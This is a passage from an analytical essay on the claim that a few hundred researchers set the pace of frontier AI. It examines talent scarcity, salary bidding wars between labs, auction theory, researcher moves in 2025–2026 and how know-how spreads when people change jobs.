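# If a few hundred researchers set the pace of frontier AI: consequences for the race between labs and states

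## The claim, and the two things it can mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that match or come close to the best available. Frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Each needs data, computing power (specialised chips and the data centres that house them) and researchers who decide how to use both. Some people who run or recruit for these labs believe that researchers matter most of the three, and that a few hundred of them worldwide set the pace at which the best models improve.

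The claim matters beyond labour economics because the labs are in a race: each lab or state gains by being ahead, and so has reason to go faster or take more risk than it would alone. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) expresses some doubt about where the finishing line is, but gives the usual answer as the automation of a great deal of human labour, worth perhaps tens of trillions of dollars a year. With that much at stake, a slightly better chance of winning is worth a lot of money, which a lab risks giving up if it spends a month on extra testing.

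A lab's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current ability, so faster progress can shrink the lead even if the gap in ability stays the same. In May 2026, one reader of *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal for a joint walk-out posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the followers were two to five months behind. The best model then scored 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while Meta's best scored 155 and xAI's 154. The leaders' score was rising by about 13.6 points a year, and at that pace five points take a little over four months. By November the record was 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That rise of 14 points in half a year is about twice the earlier pace, and at the new pace five points take only about two months.

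### How few is a few?

In 2025, eight sources involved in recruiting AI researchers gave Reuters estimates of the elite that ranged from a few dozen to around a thousand. They were counting "individual contributors", staff who do the research themselves, and believed that a very small number of them had done an outsized share of the work on large language models. In late 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted about "10,000x" researchers, exaggerating Silicon Valley's old saying that the best engineer is worth ten ordinary ones. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future* quotes the entrepreneur Naveen Rao as saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train cutting-edge models.

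A similar figure comes from China. A headhunter called York told the technology outlet 36Kr that about 200 people in the country could lead large-scale pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. A ByteDance recruiter recalled that the company's 2024 target list had a few hundred names. Both accounts appear in 36Kr's report *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

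Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has given several numbers, all for a single team rather than the whole world. Siegler, in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, quotes him in July 2025 on the need to win "50 or 70 or whatever it is, top researchers". Two months later the number was 50 to 100, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'*. By June 2026 he was saying that a dozen or a couple of dozen would be enough for a breakthrough, as Çıtak reported in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs* (2026), though he was then also promoting Biohub, his medical research organisation. Multiplying 50 to 100 by the seven companies that the walk-out proposal counts as frontier labs gives 350 to 700, which is one way to arrive at "a few hundred".

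Altman thinks the pool is far larger. In an interview reported in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025), he said the giant pay offers rest on the hope that a handful of ideas still separates the labs from superintelligence and that a "medium-sized handful of people" can find them. He added that a lab could find thousands of people capable of such work, and that there are probably tens or hundreds of thousands in the world. He said some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names".

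York and Altman can both be right, because York counts people who have done the job and Altman counts people who could do it. Only a few companies do training runs on ten thousand chips, and only a few of their employees ever lead one. Even a gifted outsider can't join York's 200 without that experience. Both men also had an interest in what they claimed. York is a headhunter, so he benefits when talent is scarce, and Altman had good reason to call his staff replaceable while Meta was trying to hire them.

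All these figures are impressions, and nobody has measured the number. Computing power, by contrast, has been measured. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Counts of researchers exist too, but they cover a much broader group, so a country could rise considerably in them without gaining any of York's 200. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* treats talent as a quantifiable input and the contest between American and Chinese models as a proxy competition for it. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* draws on that work to report that China's share of top AI researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

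There is also no good measure of an individual researcher's quality, as Epoch AI concedes. The best attempts use small, isolated tasks, whereas frontier research involves millions of lines of code, loosely defined goals and a lot of coordination. Pay isn't a good substitute, because a slightly better researcher can earn enormously more.

### Five conditions

Even an exact count of these researchers would not establish the consequences that people draw from the claim. Those consequences also depend on whether the researchers are scarce, decisive, rival (unable to work for two employers at once), portable and free to move, though few depend on all five conditions.

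Researchers are *scarce* if a lab cannot get more of them quickly. York's 200 are scarce as long as joining them requires command of a very large training run. But supply responds to demand. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that his team included extraordinary mathematicians who would never have entered the field without its recent progress. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China was producing frontier researchers who had never trained, worked or published abroad. Newcomers like these weaken the claim if they mature while the race is still on, but hardly at all if they need ten years.

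They are *decisive* if progress would be noticeably slower without them. ByteDance offers evidence on both sides. The chief of its model team, Seed, had worked mainly in search, recommendation and advertising. The company replaced him with Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models. 华尔街见闻 presents the change as proof that such a team needs a leader who has trained large models before. That may be right, but ByteDance also paid more for AI talent than any other company in China, and nobody has separated the effect of the new chief from the effect of the spending. On the other side, Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in its core research areas, so that if a competitor hires one away the other can fill the gap. An employee said that even a departure from a key post goes unnoticed. But after Seed lost nearly 70 core technical staff in a year,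 the company raised its bonus budget by 35%, which suggests it thought the losses mattered.

David Luan offers a more principled case against the idea that a few researchers are decisive. He was running Amazon's AGI research lab when Heath interviewed him for *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*. Luan thinks a frontier lab's job is to build a factory that turns out better and better models, which means working on systems, processes and infrastructure. If he is right, a lab keeps much of its skill when a star researcher leaves, because that skill is built into how the lab works.

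Economists call a good *rival* when one party's use of it prevents another's, as with a sandwich but not a song. A researcher's working time is rival. When Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in the summer of 2026 (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026), Google lost his hours and OpenAI got them. A researcher's knowledge is not rival, because a competitor can learn a method while the employer keeps the researcher. According to 华尔街见闻, some candidates explain in job interviews how their present team does things, and interviews have become the most frequent channel for leaks of technical detail.

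Value is *portable* if it moves with the person. Zhou Chang was responsible for multimodal pretraining (on images and video as well as text) at Alibaba before he joined ByteDance in late 2024. 36Kr credits him with a quick advance there that became the basis of ByteDance's video model, Seedance. Some researchers' value is less portable. Axios points out that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and teams that have worked together for a long time. One remedy is to bring the team along, as Mira Murati did when she recruited 20 OpenAI employees before announcing her own company, Thinking Machines Lab. But by August 2026 four of its co-founders had left within a year. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) argues that incumbents also have an advantage over companies founded by star researchers, because a new company needs computing power and data and must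 survive years of losses.

Last, the researchers must be *free to move*. Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines, and within days there was a report that she was rejoining OpenAI. Moving is harder for a foreigner on an American work visa. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* notes that H-1B holders who lose their job have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The rule does little to stop a star researcher who already has another offer, but it constrains someone who wants to quit in protest without a new job lined up.

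### How many would have to quit?

A question Coelho posed on LessWrong would make the claim more specific: how many researchers would have to quit to halve frontier progress over the next year? The question assumes that someone who knows every researcher's record chooses the names that would do the most damage, and that labs can hire replacements immediately. If we call the answer *n*, the claim that a few hundred people set the pace means that *n* is a few hundred, and someone who thinks it is 5,000 disagrees about a fact. Because labs can hire replacements, *n* also depends on how scarce the researchers' abilities are. Losing a brilliant researcher does no additional damage if an equally brilliant one can take over.

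The answer depends heavily on how unequal the contributions are. Coelho wondered whether one could assume about 10,000 researchers and an 80/20 rule, by which the top fifth does four fifths of the work. Suppose that is right, that progress is proportional to total contributions, and that nobody who leaves is replaced. Under a Pareto distribution, the usual model for such a rule, the top fraction *p* of people supplies a share *p*^*k* of the total, where *k* is a constant. The 80/20 rule requires 0.2^*k* = 0.8, so *k* is about 0.139, and half of all contributions come from the top 0.67% of researchers, or 67 people. If the top fifth does 70% of the work, the figure rises to about 440; at 60% it is about 1,100, and at 50% it is 2,000. Nobody knows which of these splits describes a real lab, and the resulting figures cover almost the whole range of the head counts and extend beyond it.

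Real labs would depart from this arithmetic. Hiring replacements would raise *n*. So would a shortage of computing power, because the researchers who stay could run their own best experiments on the chips freed up by those who leave. But losing a research lead may leave a whole team idle, which would lower *n*. Automation could move *n* either way. The walk-out proposal says that labs still need their researchers, but that the researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact, and some researchers told Axios much the same about their bargaining power. If that is right, *n* will grow until the question loses its meaning. Epoch AI, however, expects top researchers with deep intuition and managerial experience to become even more productive as research turns into managing many AI agents, in which case *n* could fall.

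### Judgement and recipes

So far, "researchers matter" has meant two things. A lab may want a researcher for research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. Or it may want the training recipe the researcher knows: how large to make the model, how to mix the data, and which settings and tricks work and which have failed. Epoch AI mentions both. It says that taste and intuition let a few people successfully change many parts of a training run at once, and that top researchers know trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

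The difference shows when a researcher changes jobs. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar draws a useful insight from three of them and a merely very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they find the same two. If a superstar at lab A trades places with a very good researcher at lab B, lab A drops from three insights to two and lab B rises from two to three. The superstar's judgement has moved to lab B, but the total is still five.

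Suppose instead that A's researcher knows the result of one costly experiment. 36Kr estimates that a single complete experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan in computing power, or more than a hundred million. If the researcher joins B and shares the result, B saves that money and the time. A still knows the result and can build the same models as before, so it has lost only its exclusivity. 华尔街见闻 compares this to a restaurant's best chef taking the recipes elsewhere, so that no restaurant stays ahead for long and the general standard of cooking rises.

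Keeping researchers therefore protects a lab's judgement much better than its recipes. If one of 100 equally able researchers leaves, the lab keeps about 99% of its judgement, but if all 100 knew the recipe, that one person can give it away. Recipes also become outdated as methods change, whereas somebody with good judgement can apply it to the next problem.

Most researchers have both judgement and recipes, and much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and is learned mainly by working together. Like a recipe, tacit knowledge stays with the old employer when a researcher leaves, but it takes longer to pass on. If the old employer slows down after the departure, it has lost judgement, and if it carries on as before while the new employer catches up, a recipe has spread. ByteDance's gain from hiring Zhou Chang fits either explanation, and to tell which is right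 we would need to know how Alibaba's multimodal work fared without him.

People who make the claim seldom say which meaning they intend. Zuckerberg's ideal, the smallest group able to hold the whole project in their heads, is about judgement. So is the bet Altman described, since nobody can know the recipe for an idea that nobody has had. The Chinese recruiters are mostly hiring people for the recipes they know.

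### Two worlds

The opposite view is that computing power sets the pace. In a talent-dominated world, most differences in progress between labs come from differences in who works for them, while in a compute-dominated world they come from differences in computing power. If two labs swapped their entire research staffs but kept their data centres, the lab that had been behind would soon produce the better results in a talent-dominated world, but would stay behind in a compute-dominated one.

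Both worlds need both researchers and computing power. Which of them accounts for the differences between labs depends partly on how evenly each is spread. If every lab had the same number of chips, people would explain most of the gap between labs even if nearly all progress came from adding chips. Zuckerberg justifies paying researchers so much by pointing to computing power. He argues that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it would be foolish to economise on the few people who decide how to use it. The two inputs also attract each other. Recruits, he said, ask for "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips on which models train). Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that he chose OpenAI over better-paid offers because it would put people and computing power behind his work. A lab with many chips will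 therefore tend to have strong researchers too, and its success alone cannot show which of the two produced it. Most of the AI researchers questioned for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments, and so computing power, as the main constraint.

The table sets out what people expect to follow if the few hundred do set the pace, with the conditions that each consequence needs.

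| Consequence | Conditions it needs | Judgement or recipes? |
|---|---|---|
| Labs bid against each other for researchers | All five | Mainly judgement; a recipe adds to the price while it is secret |
| Know-how spreads when people change jobs | Portable, free to move | Recipes |
| Leads shorten, leaving less time for caution | Decisive, portable, free to move | Recipes; a move of judgement can also lengthen a lead |
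| Spies target individual researchers | Decisive, portable; scarcity keeps the list of targets short | Recipes, which a spy can copy while the researcher stays put |
| States use visas and exit bans against each other | Scarce, decisive, rival, portable; the policy then restricts the freedom to move | Mainly judgement; a recipe can cross a border without its owner |
| Staff gain bargaining power over safety | Scarce, decisive, free to move | Judgement, since the employer keeps the recipes when staff leave |

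## Bidding for people who cannot be produced quickly

Suppose two labs want the same researcher, and all five conditions hold. Neither lab can find anyone else as good, both would progress more slowly without her, and only one can employ her. She is free to move, and her skill moves with her. Each lab therefore keeps raising its offer as long as she is worth more to it than she would cost. The bidding stops at roughly the most the less eager lab is willing to pay.

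This explains why pay would rise, but not how far, or whether the labs get any more research for their money.

### More money, the same people

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from the fact that spending on researchers equals their number times their average wage. If their number cannot change, every extra dollar goes into wages. Five hundred researchers who earn $2 million each cost $1 billion a year. If the labs together raise that budget to $10 billion and nobody new can do the work, the same 500 people earn $20 million each and do about as much research as before. One lab can still get more researchers by paying more, but only by taking them from another.

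Romer was writing about American tax credits and grants for corporate research, which he thought raised the demand for scientists without raising their number. He drew on *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998), which compares scientists' wages with federal research spending. That spending grew by 11% relative to the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that a significant fraction of the money had gone into higher pay, and that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Only part of the money went into higher pay, so a completely fixed supply of scientists is an extreme case.

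When Romer wrote, salaries made up most research spending, and universities spent only 5 to 7% of their research money on equipment. Frontier AI labs, however, spend heavily on chips, so a bigger budget can buy more research even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Supply also grows eventually, though judging by Romer's figures, this can take a long time. American universities awarded about as many undergraduate computer science degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, even though the personal computer and the internet had arrived in between. Doctoral programmes did grow, mostly by admitting foreigners. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates awarded each year rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for American citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 for non-citizens.

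A doctorate, however, does not put anyone among the headhunter York's 200, because that takes experience with large pretraining runs. A recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) says that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy investment in pretraining, and that fewer teams are attempting it. High pay may attract thousands of students to the field while the number of places where they could get that experience shrinks.

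If supply is tight, pay should rise for ordinary researchers as well as for stars, and in China it has. 华尔街见闻 reports that a few people in each company's model team have packages of around 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million). Each large company also has 10 to 20 people on more than 10 million, and a few dozen of the best new graduates on 5 million or more. Most researchers earn 2 to 3 million. An ordinary algorithm researcher now expects at least 2 million, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns in core areas can get 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while the average doctoral intern two years ago earned 10,000 a month.

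That last comparison exaggerates the rise, because it uses today's best-paid interns but the average intern of two years ago. Nobody believes that interns set the pace of frontier AI, but their pay has still risen because several rich companies want more people than universities can supply.

### Small differences in skill, large differences in pay

A general shortage does not explain why some researchers earn so much more than others. Epoch AI puts a postdoc's pay at around $50,000 a year, an ordinary frontier lab researcher's at around $1 million, and a superstar's at over $30 million. This gap does not necessarily mean that the superstar is hundreds of times better than the postdoc.

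The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 why this need not be so. In what he called the superstar effect, a small advantage in skill brings a large advantage in pay when one person's work can reach a big market and buyers cannot make up for lower quality by buying more. Music is the standard example. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60 to 70 million from Spotify in 2025, against $5 to 25 million for other extremely popular singers. She can reach another million listeners at almost no cost, and someone who prefers her songs does not want two by another singer instead. By contrast, even an excellent plumber can mend only one sink at a time. American wage statistics fit the theory. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

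Epoch AI argues that AI researchers resemble the singers. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and the same few models serve all of them, so one researcher's improvement can reach every user at once. If a lab earns $50 billion a year and a star makes its product 0.1% more valuable than the next-best candidate would, the difference is worth $50 million a year. If the next-best candidate costs $1 million, the lab would gain by hiring the star at any salary below $51 million. The star may then earn up to fifty times as much as the next-best candidate for an advantage too small to measure in an interview.

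The second condition matters just as much. If five ordinary researchers at $1 million each could supply the missing 0.1%, no lab would pay a star more than about $6 million. Epoch AI thinks they cannot, because a lab has enough chips for only a limited number of experiments and needs someone who can pick the right ones.

A star's value to a lab is also only an upper limit on what the lab will pay her. If no other lab wanted her, her employer could keep nearly all of the $50 million. Pay also depends on how many stars there are. Epoch AI mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers are like apple pickers. Those of the same quality reach for the same apples, so each additional one finds fewer left. If so, a few hundred equally gifted people might be indispensable as a group while any one of them added little and earned little. Even if a few hundred researchers set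 the pace, then, their salaries need not be enormous, because pay depends on how much difference one more of them makes.

### Why a raid is worth more than a hire

A race gives a lab another reason to hire a competitor's researcher, which is to deprive the competitor of her work.

Hiring a researcher from a rival can be worth more than hiring one from outside the industry, because it also weakens the rival. Suppose two labs compete for a prize of $100 billion. Each employs 100 equally good researchers, and a lab's chance of winning equals its share of all the researchers, so both start at 50%. If the first lab hires ten equally good researchers from outside the industry, it has 110 out of 210, and its chance rises to 52.4%. That is worth about $2.4 billion, or $240 million per recruit. If it hires the ten from its rival instead, it has 110 out of 200, and its chance rises to 55%. That is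 worth $5 billion, or $500 million per recruit, and about half of that value comes from weakening the rival.

Losing ten researchers would cut the rival's chance from 50% to 45%, so it too would pay up to $500 million each to keep them. If both labs bid rationally, pay rises towards $500 million whether or not anyone changes jobs. A count of departures would therefore miss much of the bidding, because it leaves out researchers who stay for a raise.

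The raider's bonus depends heavily on the number of competitors. With seven labs of 100 researchers each, a raid weakens only one of the raider's six competitors and leaves the chances of the other five unchanged.

| Contest for $100 billion | Chance at the start | Ten newcomers | Ten taken from one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 50% | 52.4%, worth $240 million a head | 55%, worth $500 million a head |
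| Seven labs | 14.3% | 15.5%, worth $120 million a head | 15.7%, worth $140 million a head |

Hiring a researcher away from a rival is worth about twice as much as an ordinary hire when there are two labs, but less than a fifth more when there are seven. Weakening a rival is therefore a strong motive when two labs are well ahead of everyone else, but a weak one when many labs are competing closely.

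If each of the 200 researchers in the two-lab version of the contest earned $500 million, their pay would total $100 billion. That is the whole prize, so the labs would be competing for nothing, which is absurd. Real labs pay far less, probably in part because their chances of winning depend on much besides their share of the talent.

### Auctions in which the loser is hurt

*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies auctions in which losing leaves a bidder worse off than before, by an amount that depends on who wins. Its example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the old missiles but feared their sale to somebody else. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and both countries paid for it. In 1994 the American government gave $350 million towards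 dismantling the weapons and another $350 million in economic aid, and Russia is thought to have cancelled debts of about $900 million.

The general result is that when the harm to the losers is large compared with the value of the object, the seller does best by collecting payments not to sell to anyone. A researcher does something similar when she lets her employer know that a rival has called and then stays for a retention bonus. The comparison is loose, because her employer also gets her work, whereas the Americans' only benefit was that the missiles were gone. But Jehiel and colleagues extended the argument to Rosen's superstars, writing that the price of hiring one will also reflect the profits a company would lose if a competitor hired the star instead.

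So a researcher has no single value, even to one lab. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) gives an example with three bidders. The figures in this version are invented. Each of three labs would gain $50 million from a star researcher's work. Labs A and B are close competitors, and each would lose $60 million if the other hired him. Lab C is a more distant competitor. A and B would each lose only $10 million if C hired him, while C would lose $30 million if either of them did.

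If A and B each expect the other to win, each will bid up to $110 million, which is the $50 million it would gain by hiring the star plus the $60 million it would lose if the other did. C drops out at $80 million, and the price ends at $110 million. If A and B instead expect C to win, neither will bid more than $60 million, and C hires the star at that price. Both outcomes are stable, so the star's price depends on whom the labs expect to win.

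Bidders may also leave stopping a rival to somebody else. In another of the economists' examples, two established companies would both be hurt if a newcomer won, though neither wants the object for itself. Each would pay to keep the newcomer out but would rather the other paid. *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) had already shown that a bidder's best strategy can be to stay away from the sale, even though this does not spare it the harm. When a start-up tries to hire from OpenAI, Google may benefit if OpenAI pays to keep its staff, and Google has little reason to contribute.

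### Meta's raids and the moves of 2026

Meta, the most conspicuous bidder of 2025, bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence lab. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, by Sequoia Capital, saw this as part of a shift in attention over the previous year from the size of computing clusters to talent. Sequoia, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, also noted a difference from sport. Players often have long contracts, whereas AI staff can leave at almost any time, so a lab that overpays for a researcher can't count on keeping them for even a year.

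The size of Meta's offers is disputed. In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of his best people had accepted. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, replied publicly that he and the two colleagues who moved with him had received no such bonus, and called the story fake news. Epoch AI still described the $100 million packages as "alleged" in May 2026. Altman's and Beyer's accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because Meta may have made a few such offers to other people. People can also come to call a package paid over several years a "signing bonus" as they repeat the story. The figure is weak evidence of what researchers at frontier labs earn.

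Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left despite what it paid them, some of them for OpenAI, Axios reported. Meta also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, so even a start-up built around one of the field's most famous researchers could lose its leader to a richer company.

Google had an even more expensive disappointment with Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of his start-up, Character.AI, and he returned as a technical leader of Gemini. Silicon Valley understood that the money was really for him, according to 钛媒体's *谷歌一夜蒸发15000亿，只因失去了两个人*. About two years later he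 left again, this time for OpenAI. Altman welcomed him by saying he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began and it "only took 10 years" (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). If we count the whole $2.7 billion as the price of his return, Google paid more than $1 billion for each year he stayed, though this surely overstates the price because Google also got the licence.

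Slow decisions at Google may have led Shazeer to leave. 虎嗅网's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) says that the conversational products he proposed after his return still had to pass reviews by several departments, which could take months. At OpenAI he became head of architecture research.

John Jumper's departure followed a day later, according to *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind.

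Lilian Weng's move in July had less to do with rival offers, at least by her own account. She wrote to her colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than ever before, and that her health could no longer sustain the stress and workload. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it was taking her back (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She was giving up a founder's responsibility for a whole company and returning to research, which may explain the odd timing. Thinking Machines now had two of its six co-founders left, and 13 of its 42 founding staff had gone (虎嗅网, 2026, *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职*).

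Retention rates are a better guide to how often people leave than famous departures are. The investment firm SignalFire published some in 2025, which 钛媒体 repeats. Anthropic kept about 80% of its staff for two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were more than eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round, and almost eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. These figures cover many people who are not stars, but DeepMind's retention rate is still hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody was fleeing Google, and Meta's suggests that spending freely does not guarantee that people stay.

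A count from China needs similar care. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) found more than a hundred moves in senior AI positions within a year at the big technology companies and six leading model start-ups. About 30 of the nearly 70 people who left ByteDance's Seed team went to Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who had led Seed's basic research on vision and now runs a multimodal team there. But a headhunter told Tech星球 that the exodus from ByteDance was partly an illusion, because the company employs so many AI staff that even a normal rate of departure produces a long list of names. Some of these people also started companies that build applications or joined traditional industries, rather than going to a rival frontier lab. Tech星球 gives the top pay as 20 million yuan, a fifth of the figure in 华尔街见闻, so top pay is uncertain too.

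### Is the war zero-sum?

In the two-lab contest, a raid is zero-sum, because the first lab gains five percentage points and the second loses five. If the raid costs anything, the two labs together are worse off. They would do better to agree not to hire from each other, but American antitrust law generally forbids such agreements between employers.

For society as a whole, a $100 million payment to a researcher is mostly a transfer from the lab's shareholders, and it uses up no labour or materials. Epoch AI suggests that the race might push spending beyond what is good for society, and compares it to high-frequency traders spending fortunes to trade slightly faster. The comparison fits some of what labs do but only partly fits salaries, because building a faster cable uses engineers and copper that could have served another purpose. If a lab's budget is fixed, though, higher salaries leave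 less money for chips.

Recruitment takes up senior people's valuable time. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, needed eight months to persuade Wu Yonghui to leave Google, according to 华尔街见闻, and Mark Zuckerberg brought home-made soup to a researcher he wanted from OpenAI. Departures also break up teams and, according to Axios, interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. At SignalFire's retention rates, if people leave independently of one another, a team of five has a 33% chance of staying together for two years at Anthropic and an 11% chance at Meta. People often leave in groups, so more teams would stay intact than these figures suggest, while others would collapse altogether.

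Goolsbee pointed out that when government spending raises scientists' wages, companies that receive no government money must also pay more, and they then do less research. Frontier labs can have the same effect on universities and small companies, which must match the higher wages or go without the researchers. In this case the bidding war changes what people work on, in addition to transferring money to researchers.

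Moving can also put people where they are more useful. When two labs swap researchers, their combined output stays the same only if everyone is equally productive in both places. If Shazeer spent months at Google waiting for approval and can now test his ideas in weeks, the industry gets more out of him. Weng may do better research now that she no longer has to run a company. Romer thought government officials were unlikely to allocate scientists better than the market, and a researcher choosing between two labs knows a good deal about where she would work best. But a lab that mainly wants to weaken a competitor may outbid one that would make better use of her skills.

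High pay also brings people into the field, which is the main way a bidding war can end in the long run, but it may not always improve their training. 华尔街见闻 reports that a graduate student earning 5,000 yuan a day as an intern wants to graduate immediately because his boss told him he could then earn 3 million a year. The industry will get him sooner, but perhaps without the research he would have done at university.

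So "zero-sum" describes the labs' chances of winning much better than it describes the effect on research. Whether society gains from the extra research depends on whether one wants the race to go faster.

### High pay and decisive researchers

The salaries do not prove that a few researchers decide the race, although people often cite them as proof. Companies do not usually waste $100 million, so the researcher is probably worth that much to the lab, but a person can be worth that much without having much influence on the outcome.

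When the prize is large enough, a lab can justify paying researchers a fortune even if they have little influence on who wins. Suppose that in the contest a lab's chance of winning is proportional to the tenth root of its number of researchers, rather than the number itself. A lab with twice as many researchers as its only rival then wins just 51.7% of the time. If the two labs instead start with a hundred researchers each and one hires ten from the other, its chance rises from 50% to 50.5%. With a prize of $100 billion, that increase is worth $500 million, or about $50 million per researcher hired.

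Pay can also change while a researcher's abilities stay the same. It rises when the market grows, when another rich bidder arrives, or when a lab fears that a particular rival will hire her. Some of the money may be for secrets or for managing a team. Epoch AI also concedes that labs might misjudge how much the quality of researchers matters, and a company that overestimates it will tend to win the bidding.

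Stock markets do not settle the question either. On 22 June 2026, the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced that they were leaving, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell by more than 7% at one point, briefly wiping out over $200 billion. 钛媒体 blames the two departures. It is more plausible that the departures made investors worry about Google itself than that investors valued two men at twice the entire prize in the contest above. The same article describes DeepMind staff who thought their lab had slipped to third or fourth place, and teams that were fighting each other for computing power. If investors were reacting to problems like these, the shares would have fallen just as far had both men retired.

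## How know-how moves with people

A lab that outbids others for a researcher pays for her future work, but it also gets much of what her old employer paid to find out. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave one reason to doubt that competing companies would spend enough on invention, which was that they cannot fully own what they discover. A company that uses an idea reveals at least part of it, whatever the law says, and Arrow added that "mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information."

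### What a researcher brings

When a researcher who has spent two years on pretraining at lab A moves to lab B, the most valuable thing she brings may be the result of one costly experiment, perhaps short enough to state in a sentence. For example, lab A may have found that a new way of arranging a model's layers keeps helping as the model grows, or that it stops helping beyond a certain size.

She also knows what did not work. Suppose lab B has ten ideas for stopping its training runs from becoming unstable, only one of them works, and each takes a large experiment to test. Trying them in random order would take an average of 5.5 experiments. If she can rule out five of the ten, the average falls to three. At 20 million yuan an experiment, near the bottom of 36Kr's range, her list of failures saves lab B about 50 million yuan ($7 million), even if she doesn't know which of the other five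 works. Her old employer will also find it hard to prove that she shared the list, because the evidence would be experiments that lab B did not run.

Settings and data mixtures are more detailed. They include how fast the model should adjust during training, what share of the data should be code, and when that share should change. Lab B must tune the numbers again because she may remember them only roughly and its data and chips are different, but it can start close to a good answer. 华尔街见闻 compares this to the early semiconductor industry, where process settings, yields and production tricks were hard to write into a patent, but a rival could get them by hiring the right engineer.

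Researchers who change labs also bring the knowledge that a method can work. After three disappointing runs, a lab has to decide whether to give up on a method or pay for a fourth. Someone who has seen the method work elsewhere can advise the lab to continue, even if she can't explain exactly how the other lab succeeded. This advantage is greatest before the other lab releases its model, because the release shows everyone that something worked, though it doesn't show what.

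When a researcher moves to another lab, her new colleagues will take longest to learn her tacit knowledge, such as how to tell from a few graphs that a training run is about to go wrong and guess why.

### Learning by hiring

Management scholars call this learning by hiring. It is hard to observe because nobody records what colleagues tell each other, so scholars have mostly looked for evidence in patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. If an engineer changes companies and her new employer's patents then cite her old employer's, she probably brought some knowledge with her.

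In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied the patents of engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. These engineers built on their old companies' ideas more often than colleagues who had never worked at those companies. The hiring company learned more from an engineer if it was not in the habit of building on its own earlier work, if her expertise was far from what it already knew, and if she worked outside its core field.

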